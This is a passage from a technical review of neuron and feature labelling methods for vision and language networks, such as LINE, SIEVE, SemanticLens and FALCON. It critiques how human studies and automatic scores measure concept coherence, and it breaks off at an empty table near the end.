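LINE already has more than half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect on CoSy before the first round. LINE selects labels by the feature's response to SDXL pictures, and the benchmark also uses SDXL pictures. This is a more likely reason for the early lead than the vocabulary alone, since INVERT had the same 1,000 class names. The drop with FLUX supports this explanation, though the drop is small. On the SigLIP measure, the loop adds almost nothing.

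The correlations are also very low. A correlation of 0.047 means the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation. For the last block of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.066 for Describe-and-Dissect, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues report 0.190 and 0.153. Their results rank the two methods in opposite orders. The two groups may have converted SigLIP's output into scores differently, so it is safer not to compare numbers across their papers.

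LINE's test is mostly independent of the language model that proposes concepts, because a separate generator draws the pictures and the network's activations determine the score. The winning score is still probably too high, because it is the best of up to 21 averages, each over only five pictures. Scoring the winning concept on new pictures would give a fairer estimate.

The search can still find a good label when the concept is missing from the initial list. On average, the language model supplied the final label for 25% of features, and when the researchers removed 90% of the initial class names, the CoSy score fell by at most 0.06. But the search needs a useful starting point. It failed to find a good description for a feature related to graduation attire, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute to the lack of related names in the initial list. The right concept can also score poorly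 if the generator can't draw it, which can happen with abstract concepts such as "weighted axis". In that case, the low score is weak evidence about the feature.

### Select, Hypothesize and Verify

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, start from the concern that some features have no clear function, so any description of them would be misleading. Their method, SIEVE, takes a probe dataset and a fixed list of concepts, and makes a single round of proposals.

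1. **Select.** SIEVE divides the 99th percentile of a feature's activations by their median and keeps the feature if the ratio exceeds 10. A feature with values of 5 and 0.2 has a ratio of 25 and passes. One with values of 2 and 0.5 has a ratio of 4 and fails. For each feature that passes, the method takes the 20 images with the highest activations.
2. **Hypothesize.** It crops the images to the area that activates the feature and clusters the crops by visual similarity. For each cluster, CLIP picks the two concepts from the list with the highest average similarity to the crops.
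3. **Verify.** Stable Diffusion generates pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures on which the feature exceeds the threshold for its top 1% of probe images. SIEVE discards every concept whose rate is below the average for all concepts.

For one feature of a ResNet-18, the caption "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26. SIEVE discards the beard caption, although its rate is far above the 0.01 expected for a random probe image. The feature may respond weakly to beards, or some of the generated images of beards may look like curly coats.

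On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 51.5% for Describe-and-Dissect. Ji and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 1.5 times over the best earlier method. However, they discard the concepts with below-average rates before computing SIEVE's average, and they don't appear to have applied the same filter to the other methods. Suppose four descriptions have rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, which average 60%. Discarding the last two raises the average to 85% without improving any description.

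Without the verification step, SIEVE scored 72.9%, still 1.26 times CLIP-Dissect's rate. But the selection step had already removed the features without a clear preference, which are probably the hardest to describe.

Each feature in the last layer corresponds to a known class, so Ji and colleagues could check the descriptions more independently by measuring how similar they were to the class names. When both methods used the same list of about 3,000 common words, SIEVE scored 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect 0.787. With Broden's concepts, SIEVE scored 0.785 and CLIP-Dissect 0.794. SIEVE therefore seems better at rejecting poor descriptions than at finding good ones.

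SIEVE's test is partly independent of CLIP, which proposes the concepts. The test uses the network's activations to evaluate them, but Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. If the right concept isn't on the list, SIEVE may accept a close substitute or discard all the proposals. If it discards them all, a reader can't tell whether the feature has no clear meaning or the right concept was missing from the list.

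Both the proposals and the test become less reliable when the images are unusual. The activation rate averaged 75.5% for a network trained on satellite photographs and 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views.

### Logical formulas

LINE returns one label by default, and SIEVE gives each cluster of crops its own labels. A formula that combines concepts can also describe a feature with several meanings.

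Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection by combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their method starts with the best single concepts, adds one concept at a time and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. In the earlier example, replacing "water" with "water AND NOT blue" might reduce the labelled area to 120 pixels, 70 of them marked. The IoU would then rise from 0.25 to 70/150, or about 0.47.

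For 512 features of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Network Dissection labelled one feature "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields had an IoU of 0.17. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 features and their formulas, and judged that 69% of the features had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

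A formula can also approximate a concept that has no label. One feature had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the images suggested that it detects vertical rails, a concept missing from Broden. A reader who saw only the formula would probably have called the feature polysemantic, because the objects seem unrelated.

The method selects and scores each formula on the same images, so the score isn't an independent test. Allowing longer formulas never lowers the best available IoU, and can raise it even if the extra concepts only fit accidents of the dataset. Mu and Andreas tested the formulas separately by constructing inputs from them and observing whether the network's predictions changed as expected.

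They applied the same search to a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The concepts were mainly words and parts of speech. One feature responded when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". The image network's predictions tended to be more accurate when features with a higher IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31). The language network's predictions tended to be less accurate (−0.60), probably because a feature that a simple formula describes well reflects a shortcut.

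### Descriptions for different levels of activation

These formulas describe only the top 0.5% of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) cluster all of a feature's non-zero activations by value and find a formula for each range. For example, a feature that responded weakly to roads, more strongly to cars and most strongly to wheels would get three descriptions.

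Searching several ranges takes much longer, so the method first computes an upper limit on each formula's IoU from the sizes and positions of the labelled areas. It can skip a formula whose limit is below the best score found so far. La Rosa and colleagues prove that this never discards the best formula among those the search considers.

The concepts still come from a labelled dataset, so the method has the same vocabulary problem as Network Dissection. But La Rosa and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't depend only on overlap. It hides everything in an image except the area that matches the formula, reruns the network and measures how similar the activations remain. If a feature needs both a wheel and a road, hiding the road will change its activations, which shows that "wheel" is an incomplete description.

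### Weighted sums of concepts

A formula such as "dog OR cat" doesn't show which animal activates the feature more strongly. Linear Explanations, a 2024 method, describes a feature with a weighted sum such as

3 × dog + 2 × cat.

A description that gives "dog" a weight of 3 and "cat" a weight of 2 predicts an activation of 3 for a picture of a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both together. The method learns the weights from the dataset's class labels or from SigLIP's estimates of which concepts each image contains. Oikarinen and colleagues think it probably gets good results because it fits the whole range of activations.

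In the comparison on ResNet-50, linear explanations based on class labels used an average of 4.4 concepts and had a correlation of 0.292, compared with 0.151 for clustered formulas with 15 concepts. When each method could use only one concept, the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations scored 0.241, CLIP-Dissect 0.190, and the version based on class labels 0.179. The SigLIP version's score isn't an independent test, because SigLIP supplied the concept estimates both for fitting the explanation and for scoring it.

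Oikarinen and colleagues also paid people to mark which images showed each concept. On these ratings alone, the SigLIP version still had the highest average correlation, at 0.178 on the ResNet-50 against 0.158 for Describe-and-Dissect. The gap is not much larger than the standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013. If a concept is missing from the list, the description again uses a substitute, but here the substitute can be a misleading mixture. For example, if the list lacks "wolf", a wolf feature might be described as a weighted sum of several dog breeds.

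Joining LINE's three best concepts with "and" also raised the average SigLIP correlation from 0.047 to 0.072. Zaigrajew and colleagues kept a single label as the default because the combinations can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

### SemanticLens: a searchable map of features

An auditor may want to know whether any feature in a network responds to watermarks, without reading thousands of captions. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, make this possible by representing each feature as a vector in the space of a model such as CLIP. The method collects the feature's top images, crops them to the relevant area and averages their CLIP vectors:

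*v* = (*q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ)/*n*.

Dreyer and colleagues found that 30 images were enough for a stable average. To search for "watermark", SemanticLens computes the cosine similarity between each feature's vector and the word's text vector, then subtracts the feature's similarity to an empty prompt. The query can also be an image.

In a ResNet50v2, a search for "person" found one feature for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network also used the dark skin feature to recognise steel drums. An auditor might want to investigate this as a fairness problem. The search also found features for watermarks.

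The shared space also lets researchers compare networks with different architectures. The method matches each feature in network M to the most similar feature in network N, then averages the similarities. Suppose M has two features with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and N has only (1, 0). The similarity from M to N is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, while the similarity from N to M is 1, because N's only feature has an exact match in M. In one comparison, a ResNet-50 with the original training used a mop-like feature for both mops and komondor dogs, while ResNet50v2 had a separate feature for komondors.

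The averaging can hide polysemantic features. If half of a feature's images have the vector (1, 0) and the other half have (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5). This average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each group, but 1 with a concept at (1, 1), which may appear in none of the images.

SemanticLens uses the same CLIP-type model to represent a feature and to choose its label, so assigning the label doesn't independently test it. Dreyer and colleagues evaluate the faithfulness of the labels separately. If a concept is missing from the list of candidate labels, the feature can remain unlabelled, and an auditor then knows to inspect it. Among the unlabelled features that mattered for the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues found features for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. But if CLIP represents a concept poorly, it may place the feature near the wrong words, and the feature may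 then be given a false label with high confidence.

They also tested whether the unwanted concepts affected the network's predictions. Pictures generated with only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person were easy to distinguish from real ox photographs by their "ox" scores. When a picture combined all three but contained no ox, the network ranked "ox" among its top five classes more than half the time.

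## Asking people whether a concept is coherent

Coherence depends on what people recognise, so the direct way to measure it is to ask them. A generated picture can show that a feature responds to school buses, but not whether a person would see school buses as the common theme of the feature's top images. Most studies give people a task they can fail, because people who are simply asked whether some pictures belong together can find something in common in almost any set.

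| Task | What the person does | What a good score requires | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection | Finds the one example that comes from another concept | The other examples resemble each other more than they resemble the intruder | 20% with five examples, 25% with four |
| Assignment | Matches a new example to one of several concepts | Each concept is uniform and differs from the other candidates | 20% with five candidates and one choice |
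| Naming | Writes a word or two for a concept | Different people see the same thing in it | No fixed level; names for different concepts serve as a comparison |
| Judging supplied words | Marks which words suit the examples | The words describe what people see | No fixed level; it depends on how readily people accept a word |

In intruder detection and assignment, the discovery method's grouping defines the right answer. A high score therefore means people sort the examples the same way the method does. It doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

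### Spotting the intruder

Fel and colleagues used intruder detection to test CRAFT, which factorises the activations of square image crops and can split a broad concept into sub-concepts at an earlier layer. Each question showed five crops from one ImageNet class, four from the same concept and one from a different concept. The participants were 36 machine learning experts and 37 people with no particular knowledge of computer vision, all unpaid volunteers.

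| | Experts | Non-experts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among a concept's crops | 70.19% | 61.08% | 20% |
| Found the intruder among a sub-concept's crops | 74.81% | 67.03% | 20% |
| Preferred the sub-concept to its parent | 76.1% | 74.95% | 50% |

Both groups did far better than guessing, so most of the concepts probably looked coherent. It is less certain that splitting them helped. The percentages are consistent with 15 questions of each kind per person, which would mean that the experts found 404 of 540 intruders with sub-concepts and 379 with ordinary concepts. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The non-experts' improvement was slightly larger and only just significant (p = 0.043).

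For the last row, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent, and chose the group that suited it better. They chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. But a narrower group would look like a better match under any method that sorted the crops by appearance, even by colour alone. The preference supports the claim that sub-concepts are more uniform, but it gives little evidence about whether the network's activations were needed to find them.

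The experts scored eight or nine points higher than the non-experts on the same kind of question. Coherence scores therefore depend partly on who is judging, so scores from studies with different participants aren't directly comparable.

The same test works for text. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns 20 concepts along with its task. During training, one language model describes each concept from its strongest examples, and another uses the description to highlight the relevant words in new texts. The training loss rises when the highlighted words differ from those the classifier assigns to the concept. Each question in the intruder test had four examples.

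| Method | Average over seven datasets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 80.7% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Cockatiel | 72.9% | 63.3% | 85.0% |
| Concept-Shap | 58.8% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| ProtoTEx | 57.1% | 35.0% | 75.0% |

ECO-Concept had the highest score on every dataset, but sometimes by very little. Every score is a multiple of 1/60, which suggests 60 answers per method and dataset. ECO-Concept would then have beaten the next-best method by 52 correct answers to 51 on the Twitter data, and by 42 to 41 on scientific citations. Over all seven datasets, its lead would be 339 to 306 out of 420, which is more convincing.

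Cockatiel and Concept-Shap explain an existing model, whereas ECO-Concept trains its classifier to have concepts that a language model can describe. Its higher score shows that such training can produce more coherent concepts, but not that an ordinary text classifier contains them.

### Matching a region to a concept

Grobrügge and colleagues used an assignment task to compare HU-MCD, which clusters image segments, with ACE and MCD. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class. Participants had to choose the concept the region most likely belonged to. They also said which of the five concepts they recognised and described each of those in one or two words.

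The researchers kept up to ten of the most influential concepts per class and represented each concept by its ten strongest examples. For every question, they drew five concepts at random. They prepared ten questions per method for each of ten ImageNet classes, which made 300 questions across the three methods.

Each of the 41 participants answered 15 of these questions, one per method for each of five classes. This gives 615 answers, or 205 per method. The participants came from the recruitment site Prolific and received £3 plus three pence for every right answer.

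| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions assigned to the right concept | 70.24% (144 of 205) | 42.93% (88 of 205) | 31.22% (64 of 205) |
| Concepts called recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Similarity of different people's names for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts of a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD's lead in the first two rows is large and statistically significant. ACE's lead over MCD in assignment is smaller (p = 0.029), and their difference in recognisability could be due to chance (p = 0.38).

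The score expected from guessing is unclear because participants could choose up to three of the five candidate concepts, or none. The whole-number counts in the table suggest that the researchers marked each answer right or wrong, with no partial credit. If an answer was right whenever it included the correct concept, a person who always picked three at random would score 60%, which is still below HU-MCD's 70.24%. Random guessing with an average of 1.56 choices per question would produce MCD's 31.22%. People probably choose more candidates when they are unsure, so this rule may have helped ACE and MCD more than HU-MCD.

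Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded anyone whose accuracy was below 20%, or fewer than three right answers out of 15. This is a poor way to remove people who guess, because someone who picks at random every time has about a 60% chance of getting at least three right. The rule can also remove an attentive person who happened to see incoherent concepts, which raises the averages. The study's separate attention checks are a better filter because they don't depend on the result. The exclusions are unlikely to explain HU-MCD's lead, though, since the same people answered questions about all three methods.

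The way each method displays its concepts might explain more of the difference between HU-MCD and MCD, because people can match a cleanly outlined wheel to other wheels more easily than they can match a block from MCD's grid. The study therefore compares the concepts and their presentation together. Showing the same HU-MCD clusters once as segments and once as grid blocks would separate the two effects.

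The ten classes are 1% of ImageNet's, and the researchers acknowledge that they need to test more, including classes that are harder to tell apart. They also conclude that incoherent concepts are infrequent in HU-MCD, which is difficult to accept when participants could not recognise a third of the concepts and assigned almost 30% of the regions wrongly.

### Recognisable but not distinct

Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but assigned fewer than a third of the regions correctly. They can recognise a concept on its own, but to assign a region they must also tell the concepts apart. Suppose all five concepts for the police van class mostly show bodywork. Each is easy to recognise as part of a van, but a participant who sees a new piece of bodywork can't tell which of the five it belongs to.

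The naming scores support this explanation. Grobrügge and colleagues turned each description into a vector with GloVe, which places words with similar uses close together, and computed cosine similarities. For MCD, the average similarity was 0.41 between names for the same concept and 0.38 between names for different concepts of a class. This gap was only 0.03, so people's words were hardly more alike when they described the same concept. The gap was 0.10 for ACE and 0.21 for HU-MCD.

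The researchers then counted a concept as recognisable only if the participant had given it a different name from the other candidates. MCD's score fell by 11.91 points to 38.43%, ACE's by 7.83 points to 37.83%, and HU-MCD's by 6.09 points to 61.03%.

Repeated names don't explain the whole difference. After this correction, ACE and MCD score about the same, yet people assigned ACE's regions correctly almost 12 points more often. MCD's block-like regions may account for some of the remaining difference. Word vectors also measure agreement only roughly. "Front" and "rear" tend to have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, even though they could accurately name two clearly different concepts.

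### Why ratings need a control

In *Concept Retrieval*, Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025) asked people to rate groups of photographs, and their study shows how generous such ratings can be. Their method starts from one photograph, searches among its neighbours in the space of an image model similar to CLIP, and returns several groups of pictures, each meant to share one idea with the original. For a picture of an astronaut, the groups included sunsets, cartoon astronauts and people on journeys with backpacks.

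Thirty-two people judged 21 groups, three for each of seven photographs. The procedure had two main steps.

1. The participant saw a group without the original photograph, rated how far its pictures shared a concept, and described the concept in one to four words. This measures consistency.
2. The participant then saw a source photograph and decided whether it contained the concept fully, partly or not at all. This measures relevance.

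Describing the concept before seeing the source photograph is a good precaution, because it stops people from choosing a description to fit that photograph.

Participants found a common concept in 95% of cases. They found that concept in the original photograph in 79% of cases (62% fully and 17% partly), compared with 33% for a random photograph and 41% for a control based on matching objects. Nizan and colleagues describe the object-matching control as a source photograph with the same objects arranged differently when they explain their method, but as a set of pictures retrieved because they contain the same objects when they report their results.

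The result for random photographs is the most useful one for interpreting the others. In a third of cases, people thought that a photograph chosen at random contained the concept they had just described. The 79% is well above this, so the groups do reflect something in the original. But the study has no control for the 95% consistency result, which would mean much less if people also saw a common concept in 80% of randomly assembled groups than if they saw one in 10%.

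Participants also compared the three groups for each photograph. In 67% of cases they said that all three showed different concepts, and in another 23% they said that two of the three did. This comparison checks for the kind of overlap that made MCD's concepts hard to assign, although giving an opinion is easier than assigning concepts correctly.

### Judging FALCON's words

A captioning method supplies the words, so people only have to check them. Kalibhat and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge words from FALCON, a captioning method that deletes words if they also fit contrasting images. For each feature, the workers saw the cropped images that activate it strongly (group A), the contrasting images (group B) and FALCON's six highest-ranked words. Three workers judged each of the 600 words.

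Precision at K is the share of the first K words that the workers marked, by vote, as related to the feature. Recall at K is the share of all related words that are among the first K. The last column, calculated from the precision figures, gives the share of related words at each rank.

| K | Precision | Recall | Related words at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.62% | 18.72% | 95% |
| 2 | 92.47% | 36.60% | 90% |
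| 3 | 88.89% | 52.77% | 82% |
| 4 | 86.82% | 68.72% | 81% |
| 5 | 85.60% | 84.68% | 81% |
| 6 | 84.23% | 100.00% | 77% |

The recall figures look like a second piece of evidence but contain no new information. The only related words the study can count are those among FALCON's own six, so

recall at K = (K × precision at K) / (6 × precision at 6).

For K = 5, this gives (5/6) × (85.60/84.23) = 84.7%, which matches the reported value apart from rounding. Recall reaches 100% at K = 6 no matter how many good words FALCON left out. If the words at all six ranks were equally good or equally bad, recall at K = 5 would be 83.3%. To measure real recall, researchers would need people to describe the images in their own words, and could then check how many of those words FALCON had found.

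The last column is more informative. It shows that the top-ranked word is almost always related and that quality then declines slowly. Words that every worker judged relevant averaged a CLIP score of 0.284, and words that every worker judged irrelevant averaged 0.067. If these are the Word Scores that FALCON uses for ranking, the irrelevant words' average is below the method's usual cut-off of 0.08, so applying that cut-off strictly would improve the lists.

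The meaning of the workers' votes is less clear, because Kalibhat and colleagues describe the task inconsistently. In their main description, the workers select the words that fit group A and not group B, but in the caption to the results, they select the unrelated words. A word is labelled unrelated if at least 65% of the workers chose it, which means at least two of the three. If the workers were choosing the words that fit, the labels would be reversed, and the 84.23% would be the share of words that they did not endorse. They were probably choosing the unrelated words, since the words listed as unanimously relevant include sensible ones such as "ambulance" and "bottle cap".

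If the workers did select unrelated words, every word they left unmarked counted as related, so a careless worker who clicked on nothing would have approved all six. The reported 79% agreement doesn't rule this out, because two workers who each approved 80% of the words at random would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them.

The number of features is also uncertain. Six hundred words would come from 100 features, but Kalibhat and colleagues plot agreement for 93. The percentages also fit 93 features, with 470 of 558 words related. The difference might come from a few tasks with poor words, which the researchers used to check whether the workers were reliable. If they left these tasks out of the results, the remaining words would look somewhat better than FALCON's words as a whole.

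### A preference test that favours contrast

In another study, Kalibhat and colleagues compared FALCON with two other captioning methods on 115 features. Workers chose the description that best fitted group A but not group B. They chose FALCON's description 86.40% of the time, MILAN's 13.47% and Network Dissection's 0.12%. Random choice would give each method about 33%.

The question gives FALCON an advantage. Group B consists of the contrasting images that FALCON used to delete words, so FALCON's list should contain few words that fit them. MILAN and Network Dissection did not use these images. "White dog" is a true description of komondors, but a worker who follows the instructions should reject it if group B shows other white dogs. The result shows that FALCON's words separate the two groups better, as the method is designed to do, but it doesn't show that 86% of its descriptions are better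 accounts of group A.

In a smaller comparison covering 91 features, workers chose between the usual version of FALCON and one that took its captions from BLIP-2, both using contrasting images. The usual version won by 58.12% to 41.8%, a much narrower margin than against MILAN. The contrasting images may explain part of that difference, but BLIP-2 may also be a stronger competitor than MILAN, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to the contrast alone. In a fairer test against MILAN, workers would choose the description that suits group A without seeing group B, or would see contrasting images that none of the methods had been given.

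Workers in these studies saw only strongly activating and contrasting images, while some other crowdsourced tests sample the whole range of activations. A word that fits the most strongly activating images may be wrong for moderately activating ones.

### Agreement between people can be misleading

People can agree on what a concept means and still be wrong. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) show this with a study of film reviews in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, although they designed the study to compare two methods of discovering concepts. Their own method, CLVQ-VAE, learns a list of vectors called a codebook. It replaces each word's activation at one layer with a nearby codebook vector, then uses that vector and some information from the original layer to predict the activations at a later layer. All the words that share a codebook vector form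 a concept. The competing method forms concepts by clustering.

The researchers took 19 sentences and found the word in each that mattered most to the language model's prediction. For each method, they drew a word cloud of the concept containing that word. Fourteen annotators saw only the clouds and guessed whether the model had classified the sentence as positive or negative. They made 266 judgments. Divided equally, that would be 133 per method, or seven per cloud.

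| | Codebook concepts | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.864 | 0.59 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 8.44 | 5.98 |
| Guesses that matched the model | 78.20% | 54.14% |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P is the share of pairs of annotators who agree and P_e is the share expected by chance. If both answers are equally common, P_e is 0.5. A kappa of 0.864 then means that 93% of pairs agreed, and 0.59 means that about 80% did.

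With clustering, the annotators agreed with one another most of the time but matched the model in only 54.14% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. They often misread a cloud in the same way. The codebook concepts did better on both measures, with 93% agreement and 78.20% accuracy. The remaining gap would arise if nearly everyone misread about four of the 19 clouds.

Garg and colleagues included similar numbers of sentences that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly. They argue that the concepts therefore reflect the model's reasoning, including its mistakes, and not only the sentiment of the text. Separate results for the two kinds of sentence would strengthen this argument. The task also has only two possible answers, so a word cloud with "superb", "funny" and "moving" would lead people to guess "positive" even if the words shared nothing more specific.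 A correct guess therefore shows only that a concept suggests a positive or negative label, which is a weaker property than coherence.

### Coherent concepts are not always useful

Other studies test whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. Sun and colleagues did this with beer reviews and news articles. For beer reviews, people predicted the classifier's answer correctly in 80.8% of cases without explanations and 98.3% with ECO-Concept's explanations. For news articles, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 86.7%.

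The beer review results also suggest that concepts can seem about equally coherent without being equally useful. ProtoTEx scored 50.0% in the intruder test and Concept-Shap 48.3%, but people who saw ProtoTEx's explanations predicted the model's output correctly in 95.0% of cases, compared with 83.3% for Concept-Shap. Confidence is not a reliable guide to usefulness either, since ECO-Concept's explanations greatly improved predictions for beer while average confidence fell from 4.52 to 4.45.

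Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with images. Participants studied examples of a network's predictions together with explanations, then predicted its answers for new photographs. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by the average accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations didn't help.

| Task | CRAFT | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased network | 1.53 | 1.15 |
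| Leaves that are hard for non-experts to classify | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.87 | 0.78 |

CRAFT helped a great deal when the network relied on a bias that people could notice. On the foxes, people did worse with either method's explanations than without any, and none of the other explanation methods in the comparison beat training without explanations. The intruder test showed that people can usually recognise what CRAFT's crops have in common, but the concepts may still lack what someone needs to predict a difficult decision.

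### What a sound study needs

Ratings of consistency or recognisability need to be compared with ratings of random groups. Ten random crops from photographs of police vans would probably look recognisable to most people, because they would show vans. If participants called 45% of such groups recognisable, MCD's 50.34% would be unimpressive. In an intruder test, random groups should score at chance, so a more useful control is groups sorted by colour or texture alone, which would show how much of the coherence depends on the network's activations.

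Researchers should choose test examples from photographs that were not used to find the concept, and should draw them from all its members, not just the strongest. A concept's ten prototypes might all show wheels while hundreds of weaker members show bumpers and kerbs, and a test with only the strongest examples would miss that difference.

Intruders and wrong candidates should come from the same class as the concept, as they do in the studies of CRAFT and HU-MCD. People can easily pick out a zebra's stripes among four pictures of van wheels, even if the wheels come from several concepts. Distractors from the same class test whether a concept differs from its neighbours, which was MCD's main weakness.

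A study also needs enough answers and enough concepts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies of 60% and 70%, researchers need about 350 independent answers per method. Extra answers about the same few concepts don't measure how the method performs on other concepts. With only 19 word clouds, a success rate of 78% has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, however many people read each cloud.

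The sample should include features that are difficult for a method to describe. The ratings of FALCON's words, for example, cover only the minority of features with enough strong activations to qualify. Drawing features at random from the whole layer and counting every feature without a usable description as a failure would show how much of the network people can understand.

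## Scoring coherence automatically

CFM, the image model with a built-in sparse autoencoder, has 8,192 concepts. Wittenmayer and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate the consistency of 908 of them, at ten cents a rating and five ratings per concept. Rating all 8,192 this way would cost about $4,100 and take about 170 hours of work. That is affordable once, but the researchers also compare nine versions of the model in one set of experiments, and each version has new concepts to rate. Automatic scores replace the human raters with an embedding model, a set of labelled images or a language model.

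### Average similarity

The simplest score takes a concept's *n* strongest examples, uses a model such as CLIP to turn each one into a vector *e* of length 1, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

similarity = (sum of *e*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ over all pairs *i* < *j*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Suppose a concept's top four images show two morels and two rockets. The two morels have a similarity of 0.9, as do the two rockets, and each morel has a similarity of 0.3 to each rocket. The score is the average over the six pairs, (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3)/6 = 0.50. Four images with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair get the same score, so the average can't distinguish a concept with two clear meanings from one with a single vague theme.

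Some calculations also include each image's similarity with itself, which is always 1. If the true average is *s*, this changes the score to

*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*.

A true average of 0.50 becomes 0.545 for 11 images, the smallest group that FALCON accepts, but only 0.505 for 110 images. A fixed threshold of 0.52 would therefore keep the small group and reject the large one, although their images are equally similar.

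The score also needs a baseline. A score of 0.9 would be high for holiday photographs but low for the skin lesions that Bouanani and colleagues studied, where even highly activating and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96.

### Weighting by activation

Any fixed number of top images suits some features better than others, because one feature may respond to thousands of images and another to only a few. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score, which uses every image in a large set and gives more weight to images that activate the feature more strongly. Computing it takes three steps.

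1. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
2. Give each pair of different images a weight equal to the product of their rescaled activations.
3. Average the pairs' similarities using these weights.

Suppose two koala photographs have rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8, and a hockey photograph has 0.1. The koalas' similarity is 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the hockey picture. The weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is

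(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08) = 0.77.

An unweighted average would give 0.43.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A feature active in 50 of 50,000 images could then score at most about 0.000001. Since the paper reports scores up to 1.00, the researchers presumably divided by the total weight.

They applied the score to CLIP, using a different image model, DINOv2, to measure the similarities. At each of five layers, the best of CLIP's own features scored 0.01. The best direction from BatchTopK autoencoders with no more directions than the layer had features scored between 0.57 and 0.73 across the layers. Matryoshka autoencoders of the same width did better, with best scores of 0.83 to 0.86 at three of the layers. With 64 times as many directions, the best BatchTopK score was 1.00 at every layer.

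The rescaling may exaggerate this contrast. An ordinary feature often takes both positive and negative values, so rescaling puts a typical image near 0.5 instead of 0. Suppose such a feature's top 50 images, out of 50,000, all show koalas. They form 1,225 pairs, but there are more than a billion other pairs, which typically have a quarter of the maximum weight. The score would be close to the average similarity of random photographs, however coherent the top images were. A direction from a sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because it is inactive for most images. Some of CLIP's features are indeed polysemantic, including one that responds to mobile phones and rulers, but a fairer comparison would use the same number of top images for both kinds of feature.

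Very rare directions have the opposite advantage. If a direction responds to only two photographs in the set, its score is the similarity between those two, so a near-identical pair would score almost 1. A wide autoencoder also offers more chances for one direction to score well, so the best score can rise even if the typical direction doesn't improve.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Embedding scores usually compare whole images or crops. If people have outlined and named the objects in a dataset, researchers can instead check whether a concept's activation map matches those outlines. Wittenmayer and colleagues adapted three such measures for CFM. Two use intersection over union (IoU), Network Dissection's measure of overlap.

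- **Locality.** For each label in each image, take the concept with the highest IoU, then average these values. A different concept can win in every image.
- **Consistency.** For each label, average every concept's IoU over the images that contain both, take the concept with the highest average, then average over the labels. The same concept has to match the label in different images.
- **Impurity.** For each concept in each image, find the share *p* of its activation that falls on each label or the background, and compute the entropy −Σ *p* log *p*. Average this over images and concepts. Lower is better.

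Suppose three photographs each show a wheel, and each of three concepts has an IoU of 0.6 with the wheel in a different photograph and 0.1 in the other two. Locality is 0.6, but consistency is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.27. If each concept were completely inactive in the two photographs it matches badly, consistency would also be 0.6, because the average leaves out images where the concept is inactive.

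Impurity is 0 if all of a concept's activation in an image falls on the wheel, and 0.69 if it divides equally between wheel and road. But the measure uses the entropy within each image, so it doesn't detect polysemanticity across images. A concept that responds only to wheels in one photograph and only to dogs in the next still has an impurity of 0.

Which version of a model is best can depend on the measure used. The table shows results for CFM on images with labelled parts. The last column gives the C² score, which uses DINOv2 instead of human labels to measure how consistently a concept marks similar content.

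| Version of CFM | Locality | Consistency | Impurity (lower is better) | C² score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
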